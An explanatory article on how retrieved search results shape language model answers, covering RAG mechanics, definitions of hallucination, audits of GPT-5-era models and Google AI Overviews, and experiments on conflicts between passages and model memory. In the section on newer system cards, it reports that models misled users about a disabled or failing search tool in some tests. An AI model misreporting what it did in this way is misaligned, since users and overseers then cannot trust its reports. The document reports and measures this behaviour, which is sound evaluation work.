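# How retrieved search results steer language model answers, and when they lead to hallucination

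## How search results enter a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and it picks up many facts along the way. The facts it learned in training and can state without retrieved text are its *parametric knowledge*, named after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Researchers also call this knowledge the model's memory. It has gaps, stops at the date when training ended, and comes without sources. Many AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, therefore run a web search and place the results in the model's input before it answers. Answering with text fetched from a search engine or a document store is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and the fetched text in the model's input is the *retrieved context*.

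Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a 400-million-parameter text generator to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, and trained the system to answer each question using the few passages that best matched it. On one standard set of questions, the system answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 36.6% for the best model that didn't use retrieval, which had 11 billion parameters.

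### From the question to the retrieved text

Suppose someone asks an assistant what year the Tarnholt Bridge opened. The bridge and the web pages about it are invented. In this example, construction began in 1931 and the bridge opened to traffic in 1934. A given model's training data may or may not mention the bridge.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Google's documentation for the Gemini models, the model analyses the prompt, judges whether a search could improve the answer, and then writes one or more queries. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's page for developers who use the Claude models, Claude searches for information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly on established facts. The opening year of an obscure bridge is hard to place under this rule because it is an established fact that the model may never have learned.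 An assistant that skips the search will answer from memory.

If the model searches, it turns the question into a query. In Anthropic's example, a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born becomes "claude shannon birth date". Our question might become "tarnholt bridge opening year".

A search system then ranks pages or passages against the query. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, one neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, another does the same for each passage, and the product of the two lists is the passage's score. A high score means that the passage resembles the sort of text that answers such a question. A passage that dates the opening to 1931 and one that dates it to 1934 would score about the same. Web search engines use other signals as well. Google says that its search engine looks for signs of expertise and trustworthiness, such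 as links from other prominent websites. This is the closest that the ordinary pipeline comes to checking truth, but it assesses the standing of a page rather than the sentences in it, so a popular tourist site with the wrong year could still rank first.

A search usually returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. Developers can adjust how much of this text reaches the model. OpenAI's web search documentation, for example, lists low, medium and high settings. If the snippet ends before the sentence with the opening year, the model has to answer without it, even though the search found the right page.

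### One sequence of text

Software writes everything the model needs into a single input. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains a widely used library of models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens." Tokens are words or parts of words, each coded as a number. Special tokens mark each message's start, end and role. During training, a model learns what these markers mean.

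OpenAI (2025) gives one such sequence in full in its guide to the format of its gpt-oss models, using a question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence starts with the general settings, the developer's instructions with a list of available tools, and the user's question. Next are the model's note that it needs the weather tool, its call to that tool, and the tool's output (sunny, 20 degrees). The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there. Web results can arrive in the same way, as the output of a tool. In the bridge example, the snippets would appear a few lines below the question, in the same string of tokens.

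The roles in this format are ranked, with tool output lowest, so the model should not follow a command on a web page to ignore the user. But the ranking applies only to conflicts between instructions. It does not determine whether a year in a snippet should outweigh a different year in the model's memory, which is the kind of conflict that matters for factual answers.

A model also has no direct knowledge of where a stretch of text came from. It has to infer this from cues in the sequence, and that inference can be fragile. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a related problem by giving 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text and then types a casual remark on the line below. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. An extra blank line did not significantly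 improve any model's results. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20 models and cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 19.0% to 2.0%. These rates do not carry over to web results, because formats like the one for gpt-oss already mark tool output, but models still need those markers to tell where the text came from.

### From the sequence to the answer

The model then produces its answer one token at a time. If *x* is the question with its instructions, *z* the retrieved text and *y* an answer made of *N* tokens, the probability of that answer is

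$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the question, the retrieved text and the answer so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Suppose the answer so far is "The Tarnholt Bridge opened in". Without snippets, a model whose training data never mentioned the bridge might spread its probability over dozens of years, but if three snippets give 1934, it may put nearly all of its probability on that year.

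A model still draws on what it learned in training when it has retrieved text to read, because the same parameters compute the probability of every token. Lewis and colleagues observed their system using both sources within a single sentence about Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved passage mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*. The system relied heavily on the matching passage for the first word of each title, and after that on no passage in particular. The generator could complete *The Sun Also Rises* without any passages. The system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. An answer can therefore mix copied and remembered content, and its wording may not show which parts are which.

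The formula has no term for whether *z* is true. If every snippet said 1931 instead of 1934, the calculation would follow the same steps. A model may well have learned to give less weight to text that looks dubious, and experiments can measure how much, but this does not check the passage against the facts. Anthropic and Google both attach links to the answer so that readers can see which page a claim rests on, but readers still have to find out whether the page is right.

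### Results loaded in advance, and results gathered in a loop

In the process described so far, the search happens once. One of OpenAI's interfaces for developers works this way, and the model always retrieves from the web before it responds. In the other, newer interface, the model chooses whether to search, and reasoning models can also open a page, look for a phrase within it and refine their searches as they read. A language model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer is a *search agent*.

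*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the agent to three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. The agent chooses each action based on its history, which contains the question, its previous actions and their results. A search adds a list of titles, addresses and snippets to the history, and a fetch adds the text of a page. The agent repeats this until it stops and writes its answer. The loop can be short or very long. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and that comparative research takes ten or more. On four sets of hard questions that Yu and colleagues used, an agent built on the open-weight model MiroThinker-30B averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task.

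The two arrangements differ in who selects the text, but the generation step is the same. When software loads the results in advance, the search engine's ranking largely determines what the model will see, and the model cannot search again if the snippets lack the opening year. An agent can open the full page or write a better query, but its choices also shape its evidence. If it searches for "tarnholt bridge opened 1931", it will tend to find pages that contain 1931. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool also let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach its input.

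### Unfaithful answers and faithful errors

A *hallucination*, in the broad sense, is a statement given as fact that is false or that the model's evidence does not support. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which depart from verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the input text, ignore it, or invent information that is not in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness hallucinations with a summary in which the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. For RAG, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) also counts an answer as a hallucination if it goes beyond the sources without contradicting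 them.

An *unfaithful answer* is one that the retrieved context does not support, whether or not it is true. For example, if every snippet dates the opening of the Tarnholt Bridge to 1934 and the model answers 1931, the answer is unfaithful. A *faithful error* is a false answer that correctly repeats what a retrieved source says, as when every snippet wrongly gives 1931 and the model repeats that date.

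An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its sources. For example, every snippet may give 1931 while the model answers 1934, the correct year, which it learned in training. This answer fails a test of faithfulness but passes a test of accuracy, so a figure for "hallucinations" means little unless readers know which of the two the researchers measured. Training a model to stick more closely to its sources should reduce unfaithful answers, but it won't stop the model from repeating errors in those sources and may well make it do so more often.

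A model can also decline to answer or say that the evidence is insufficient, which is called *abstention*. When it does answer, it can express more or less confidence. *Calibration* is how closely that stated confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

### Five sets of results for one question

According to *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model should ideally give the correct answer if the retrieved text, combined with its parametric knowledge, contains enough information. Otherwise it should abstain or ask for more. This rule applies to the bridge as follows.

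| Search results | Example | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| All agree and are right | Three pages give 1934 | 1934, with the source and high confidence |
| All agree and are wrong | Three pages give 1931 | 1934, if the model has good grounds for it in memory, with a note that the pages differ; otherwise 1931, attributed to the pages |
| Contradict one another | Two pages give 1934, one gives 1931 | Both years with their sources, and a judgement between them if the pages offer grounds for one |
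| On topic, but without the year | Pages on the bridge's length, its engineer and its repainting in 1962 | A plain statement that the pages do not give the year; a further search if possible; a remembered year only with a label that it comes from memory |
| Nothing | An empty list | A statement that the search found nothing; then as in the row above |

In the second row, perhaps one page confused the start of construction with the opening and the other two copied it. A model with no stored information about the bridge can't distinguish three pages that agree on 1931 from three that agree on 1934, unless the pages carry some trace of the copying. It would therefore be unfair to require the true year here, but it is fair to require suitable confidence. If unanimous pages are right 95 times in 100, then 95% confidence is well calibrated, even when the pages are wrong.

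The rule is a little too blunt for contradictory pages. Joren and colleagues class contradictory text as insufficient, which suggests that the model should abstain. But someone who asks about the bridge is better off with two sources and their dates than with a refusal. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. Sometimes the pages turn out not to conflict, as when one of them explains that work began in 1931.

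If the retrieved pages are about the bridge but lack the year in question, the model may copy 1962, the year of the repainting, because it appears in the input. An empty result gives the model nothing to copy. In Anthropic's tool, a search that matches no pages returns an empty list rather than an error message, and the model continues from there. The empty list is poor evidence about the bridge, since a misspelled name would produce the same result.

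## How much search reduces errors in deployed assistants

The cleanest way to measure how much search helps is to give one model the same questions with search on and with it off. OpenAI has published a few such comparisons. Outside auditors can't turn off search in someone else's product, so they count the errors that remain with it on.

### One model with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with the GPT-5 models, covers both settings. OpenAI took open-ended prompts from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact prompts ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts ask for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each response. Other copies of o3 then used a web browser to check the claims in batches of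 ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that are wrong, so it measures accuracy rather than faithfulness.

| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific objects (LongFact) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
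| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

OpenAI found that o3 and gpt-5-thinking both made fewer errors with browsing on, across all three test sets. Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors. For broad concepts, it removed about a quarter of o3's errors and a little over a third of gpt-5-thinking's. The difference is probably because biographies are full of dates and job titles that a model may have seen only a few times in training but can look up on a web page. The choice of model mattered more than browsing, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors on all three sets with browsing off than o3 did with it on.

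The comparison probably overstates the benefit of search somewhat, because the grader also relies on the web. The grader can look up a date that a model gets wrong from memory and catch the error, but if the model copies a wrong date that most pages repeat, the grader is likely to find the same pages and mark the claim true. This method misses many errors that models copy faithfully from their sources, including false claims that nothing online corrects.

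OpenAI also tested the models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. The grader was again a language model with web access. When people judged the same claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is a reasonable defence of the grader, but because people disagreed with a quarter of its verdicts, small differences between models are weak evidence that one makes fewer errors than another.

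### What the GPT-5.2 figures count

News reports put GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at a hallucination rate of 10.9%, or 5.8% with web access. A Mashable article reposted by Techboyis, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), gives both numbers but does not define the rate. Lyubimova's short summary of the same results for an AI news site identifies 5.8% as the share of responses with at least one major error and puts the share of wrong claims at 0.8%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is consistent with this reading. It reports a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events, which would be unlikely if 5.8% of all claims were wrong.

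About one response in 17 contained a major error with browsing on. The 10.9% figure likely counts the same thing, and if so, browsing nearly halved the share of responses with a major error.

That is a net effect. Search corrects some answers that the model would have got wrong from memory, and it may spoil others that the model would have got right. If *f* is the share of responses that search fixes and *s* the share that it spoils, then

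$$e_{\text{on}} = e_{\text{off}} - f + s$$

where the two *e* terms are the error rates with browsing on and off. For GPT-5.2, *f* − *s* comes to 5.1 percentage points. Search might have fixed 5.1% of responses and spoiled none, or fixed 8% and spoiled 2.9%. The totals can't distinguish these cases, although the second would mean that half of the remaining errors came from search itself. And since the model chooses when to search, some responses with browsing on may still have come from memory.

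Figures from different cards can't be compared directly either. In August, GPT-5's thinking model had errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. In the December comparison, by Lyubimova's account, the rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The model may have changed, since OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, and the prompts or the grading may have changed too. GPT-5.2 had major errors in 5.8% of its responses in December, which is worse than GPT-5's August rate but better than GPT-5's rate in the same December test.

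### Newer system cards

OpenAI's later reports say less about how much search helps. According to AI Tool Briefing's *GPT-5.3 Instant Review*, OpenAI gave only relative improvements over the previous Instant model: 26.8% fewer hallucinations with web access and 19.7% fewer without. Both figures compare the new model with the old one, so they don't show how much hallucination rates differ with and without web access.

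OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on harder prompts, taken from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. If a response makes *n* claims and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a hypothetical example, ten claims at a 2% error rate give an 18% chance of at least one error, and so do thirteen claims at 1.5%. A model that makes fewer errors per claim can therefore produce as many flawed answers as before if its answers are longer.

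OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds two sets of prompts, one with many factual questions and one with difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the second set. OpenAI cautions that its results on these prompts do not reflect how often the model errs in ordinary use.

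The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The section does not compare results with browsing on and off.

Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a known mistake has gone away. As a measure of progress, they favor newer models because they were chosen for containing older models' errors. If errors are partly random, a new model that is no better overall will still look better on these conversations.

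All of these tests depend on a working search tool. When evaluating GPT-5, OpenAI also ran browsing tasks with the tool disabled or returning error codes, and measured how often responses misled the user about this. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. On a test of the same kind, it was 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. When evaluating Astra, OpenAI counted answers that did not mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave such answers ten times as often as Astra.

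### Claims that the cited pages do not support

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, and Google says more than 2 billion people see them. A Gemini model writes them from retrieved pages and cites those pages. Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might."

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested whether the pages cited in Overviews support the claims made there. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. Cited pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed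 with one another over 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and upheld 98.

This audit detects claims that an answer's sources don't support, but it misses errors that the answer repeats from its sources. One Overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although a cited page explained that the craft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another said that Coachella tickets were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned, though the claim may well be true.

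The 11.0% is better treated as an upper limit. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflate the rate. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category passed, largely because forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

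Choosing more credible sources may do little to reduce unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of the sources cited in Google's Overviews and the share of supported claims. A model can add an unsupported detail when summarizing an excellent page as easily as when summarizing a poor one. Google also seems to choose its sources with some care already. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the other results on the first page.

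### Accuracy and support measured together

The AI company Oumi checked accuracy and support in the same Overviews, in an analysis that The New York Times reported in April 2026. The analysis used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), Oumi analyzed 4,326 Overviews and found 85% accurate under Gemini 2 and 91% under Gemini 3.

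The system was right more often with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but its links were less useful for confirming its answers. The Decoder reported that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. One possible explanation is that Gemini 3 retains more facts from training and relies on them more. Another is that it finds a fact on one page and links to a different one. Oumi's figures are compatible with both explanations.

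Oumi checked 4,876 individual claims in Overviews produced with Gemini 3 and found that the cited pages supported 67% of them. Claims in wrong Overviews made up 8% of the total, and the cited pages supported half of those. Some of these supported claims will be faithful errors. Others are probably true details surrounding a wrong answer. For example, Search Engine Land describes a case in which Google gave the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death.

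Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* and Search Engine Land both report versions of this reply. The first objection applies to the 91% figure, because right answers can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, but it matters little for the finding on support, which needs no answer key. The second is fair, but Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending on Google and still found a substantial rate of unsupported claims. TechSpot adds that Oumi relied on AI tools for grading and that Google can produce different Overviews for the same query seconds apart.

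TechSpot also reports that in Google's internal testing, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search. The difference between that figure and Oumi's 9% is not a reliable measure of how much search helps, because the two numbers come from different testers. The computer scientist David Bader points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

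### Why the percentages do not line up

Both audits covered the same product within a few months of each other, yet Xu and colleagues found 11% of claims unsupported and Oumi found 33%. The audits used different questions and divided the text into claims differently, with about three claims per query in Oumi's data and about 13 per Overview in Xu and colleagues' larger study. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported when a page backed it only in broader terms. The gap almost disappears when measured by answer, since 58% of Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with about half in Oumi's.

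The choice of questions alone can greatly change a model's measured error rate. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact's questions about broad concepts, but its hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 40%. A long answer about a broad concept contains many easy facts, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one fact that may be hard to recall.

Some audits count errors of attribution instead. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how eight AI search engines cite news. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools fabricated links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. Even when a copied article supports every sentence of an answer, citing it can send the reader to the wrong publisher.

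None of these error rates has a human baseline, although web pages also contain mistakes and people misread them. The Decoder argues that Overviews should be judged by whether users end up with more correct information than they would have had without them. For example, 91% accuracy would be an improvement if people working from a list of links reached 80%, but a loss if they reached 95%. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied, but neither measure shows whether users were better informed.

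Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times since December 2025, and Oumi's accuracy figure rose by six points between late 2025 and early 2026. The share of correct answers without full support also rose over those months, so older audits may overstate some error rates and understate others.

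## One retrieved passage against the model's memory

A more controlled experiment can show how often a retrieved page replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which turning search on and off can't. Researchers ask a model a question without retrieved text and record its answer. Then they ask again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. They call a contradiction between retrieved text and parametric knowledge a *context-memory conflict*.

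In one well-known early study, models given false passages often kept the answer they had learned in training, while in another early study they gave it up about 96% of the time. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the passages.

### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the right answer and replaced every mention of it with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers tested versions of a text generator called T5 that they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. They scored the models with a memorization ratio,

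$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share on which it gives the substitute. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on general search questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. Both also gave many answers that matched neither.

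Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write the contradicting passage from scratch. They asked a model for its answer and the background behind it, chose a different answer of the same type, and told ChatGPT to invent support for it. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, has a royal palace and is listed on the government's website. When ChatGPT was given two such passages and none supporting its own answer, it kept that answer in 3.7% of the cases where it chose either its own answer or the contradicting one. The 96% figure comes from this result. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of cases.

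Xie and colleagues also tried name swaps on the same models, which mostly kept their trained answers. In their example, London replaces Washington, D.C. in a sentence about the US capital, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. A passage written from scratch avoids leftover clues like this. Comparing the two kinds of passage on the same models gives much better evidence that the writing matters than comparing the two papers, which tested very different models.

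The 96% probably includes many cases where ChatGPT switched from a wrong answer to the right one, though. When a model's own answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues used the true answer for the contradicting passage. ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of the original questions wrongly from memory, about as many as it had answered correctly.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the effect of fluent text on 31 open models. They replaced a single false statement, such as a wrong capital for a country, with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models' preference for the false answer rose, with a median increase of 0.19 in probability. The researchers also tested the single statement with an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. The rate of following the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older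 model, but fell by as much as 39 points in some newer models. The added paragraph gave no evidence for the false statement, so part of the effect of a longer passage could come from its length or layout rather than its persuasiveness.

Model size and training also affect how often a model answers from memory instead of the passage. Among the T5 models, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency across their 31 models. One reason is that small models have memorized fewer facts, and several of the 31 could not name the author of a single book in the test. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the memorization ratio can't distinguish a model that abandons a memorized answer from one that never had it. Training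 can also nearly stop a model from ignoring the passage. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on one set of familiar questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that systems trained to read many passages at once also rarely answer from memory.

### One false sentence, several prompts

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In one, the model sees only a document. In another, it also sees its own answer. In the third, the task determines which source should take priority. To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and sorted them into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. A program then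 picked a wrong answer of the right type for each question and stated it in one plain sentence. One sentence names David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis actually directed.

Five models saw these sentences under several prompts:

- **Sentence alone.** The false sentence comes first and the question follows, with no other instructions.
- **Reminder.** The message begins by telling the model what it answered earlier, then gives the false sentence and the question.
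- **Earlier answer.** The conversation already contains the question and the model's own reply. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, adds the false sentence and asks again.
- **Own knowledge.** The prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge, and warns that the document may contain errors.

The last prompt used 100 of the questions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

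| Model | Sentence alone | Reminder | Earlier answer | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Claude followed a false sentence almost every time when that sentence stood alone, but 14 points less often after committing to its own answer. Its own words in the conversation also affected GPT-5.5, but a reminder made almost no difference. Jeripity Venkata suggests that such models treat a reminder as more text from the user rather than as something they have said. The comparison is imperfect because only the version with the earlier answer includes a statement that a new source disagrees, which could by itself make a model more cautious.

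The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence in essentially every case. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed it in between 6% and 71% of cases. So Claude and GPT-5.5 could usually still give their trained answer with the false sentence in their context, but they didn't do so by default.

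The 99.1% is hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't specify whether to answer from the passage or from memory. A person who reads "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" might reasonably take it for a reading exercise and answer London, so the result partly measures how models interpret an unclear request. Real search results are also usually longer than one sentence and marked as tool output.

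Many of the facts were also obscure. Without a document, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they often didn't have the right answer to begin with. Under the reminder prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence almost equally often on questions it had answered correctly (98.2%) and on those it had got wrong (98.3%). Llama followed it much more often on questions it had got wrong (83.0%) than on those it had answered correctly (56.6%).

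### Famous facts and obscure ones

Models hold on to well-known facts more firmly, at least once they have committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to the results of the earlier-answer prompt. If *p* is the probability that a model follows the false sentence and *v* is the subject's monthly page views, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta \ln(v+1)$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of following, and *a* is a constant that sets the starting level. The coefficient *β* was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models. When page views grow by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on this logarithmic scale), the odds fall by roughly a third.

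Claude's coefficient was −0.391, and in the group with the fewest page views it followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time. If that rate holds for a film with 100 views a month, the odds of following the false sentence are 95.3 to 4.7, or about 20 to 1. A film with 10,000 views has a hundred times as many, a difference of 4.6 units on the logarithmic scale. This multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>−0.391 × 4.6</sup>, or about 0.17, which reduces them to 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. With a coefficient of −0.50 and the same starting point, the probability would be 67%. Claude's measured rate in the most popular group, where some subjects have hundreds of thousands of views, was 71.7%. So Claude follows false sentences less often when the subject is famous, but even after stating the right director of a famous film, a model may well switch when a user adds one false sentence.

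A regression coefficient alone can mislead. Gemini had the steepest one, yet it followed the passage only slightly less often for famous subjects (94.5%) than for obscure ones (96.0%). The regression left out answers that matched neither option, and without them Gemini may have started so close to 100% that even a large cut in the odds changed the rate little. When the analysis included those answers, the effect for Gemini was no longer statistically significant.

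Popularity isn't a reliable guide for every model either. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it had a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models and essentially none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two were trained on far more text than the older models, and that text may have mentioned even the rare countries often enough for popularity not to matter. If so, page views will predict less as training sets grow.

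### Implausible values

Whether a model follows its memory or the passage depends on what the passage says as well as how well known the fact is. The clearest demonstration of the passage's effect is still an older study, *ClashEval*. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates, then altered the answer in a reference document by varying amounts. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. Changes to names ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to comical (Blob Lawnface).

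Models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, and the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This suggests that a plausible error is more likely to mislead a model than an absurd one. For example, a model would have trouble rejecting a web page that gives the year construction began on a bridge as the year it opened.

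Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their original answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the average probability of its tokens. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus was better at separating good documents from bad ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. These models and their rates are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can discount a passage based on its content alone.

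### When memory should win

Following the passage is often what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract needs the dates in the contract, but someone who asks whether a viral post is true needs a model that can disagree with the post. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) built this difference into their tests in *Task Matters*. They identified claims in each model's memory, wrote passages that agreed or disagreed with them, and used the same passages in five kinds of task, ranging from copying out a sentence, which requires no knowledge, to answering purely from memory.

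Some of the contradictions were plausible and others were not. For example, if a model answers that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. The instruction failed most often when the contradiction was believable. GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake of relying on its own knowledge when the task called for the passage alone. Its accuracy on those tasks was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. Making the model rely more on passages would improve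 its accuracy on tasks that call for the passage but reduce it on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge.

The 33.7% seems inconsistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The studies tested different models, but the difference in materials probably explains more of the gap. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and presented them as full passages. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen wrong answers, some of them absurd (one named an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul), and warned the models of possible errors. The 6.1% probably understates how often a model would follow a false claim on a well-written web page.

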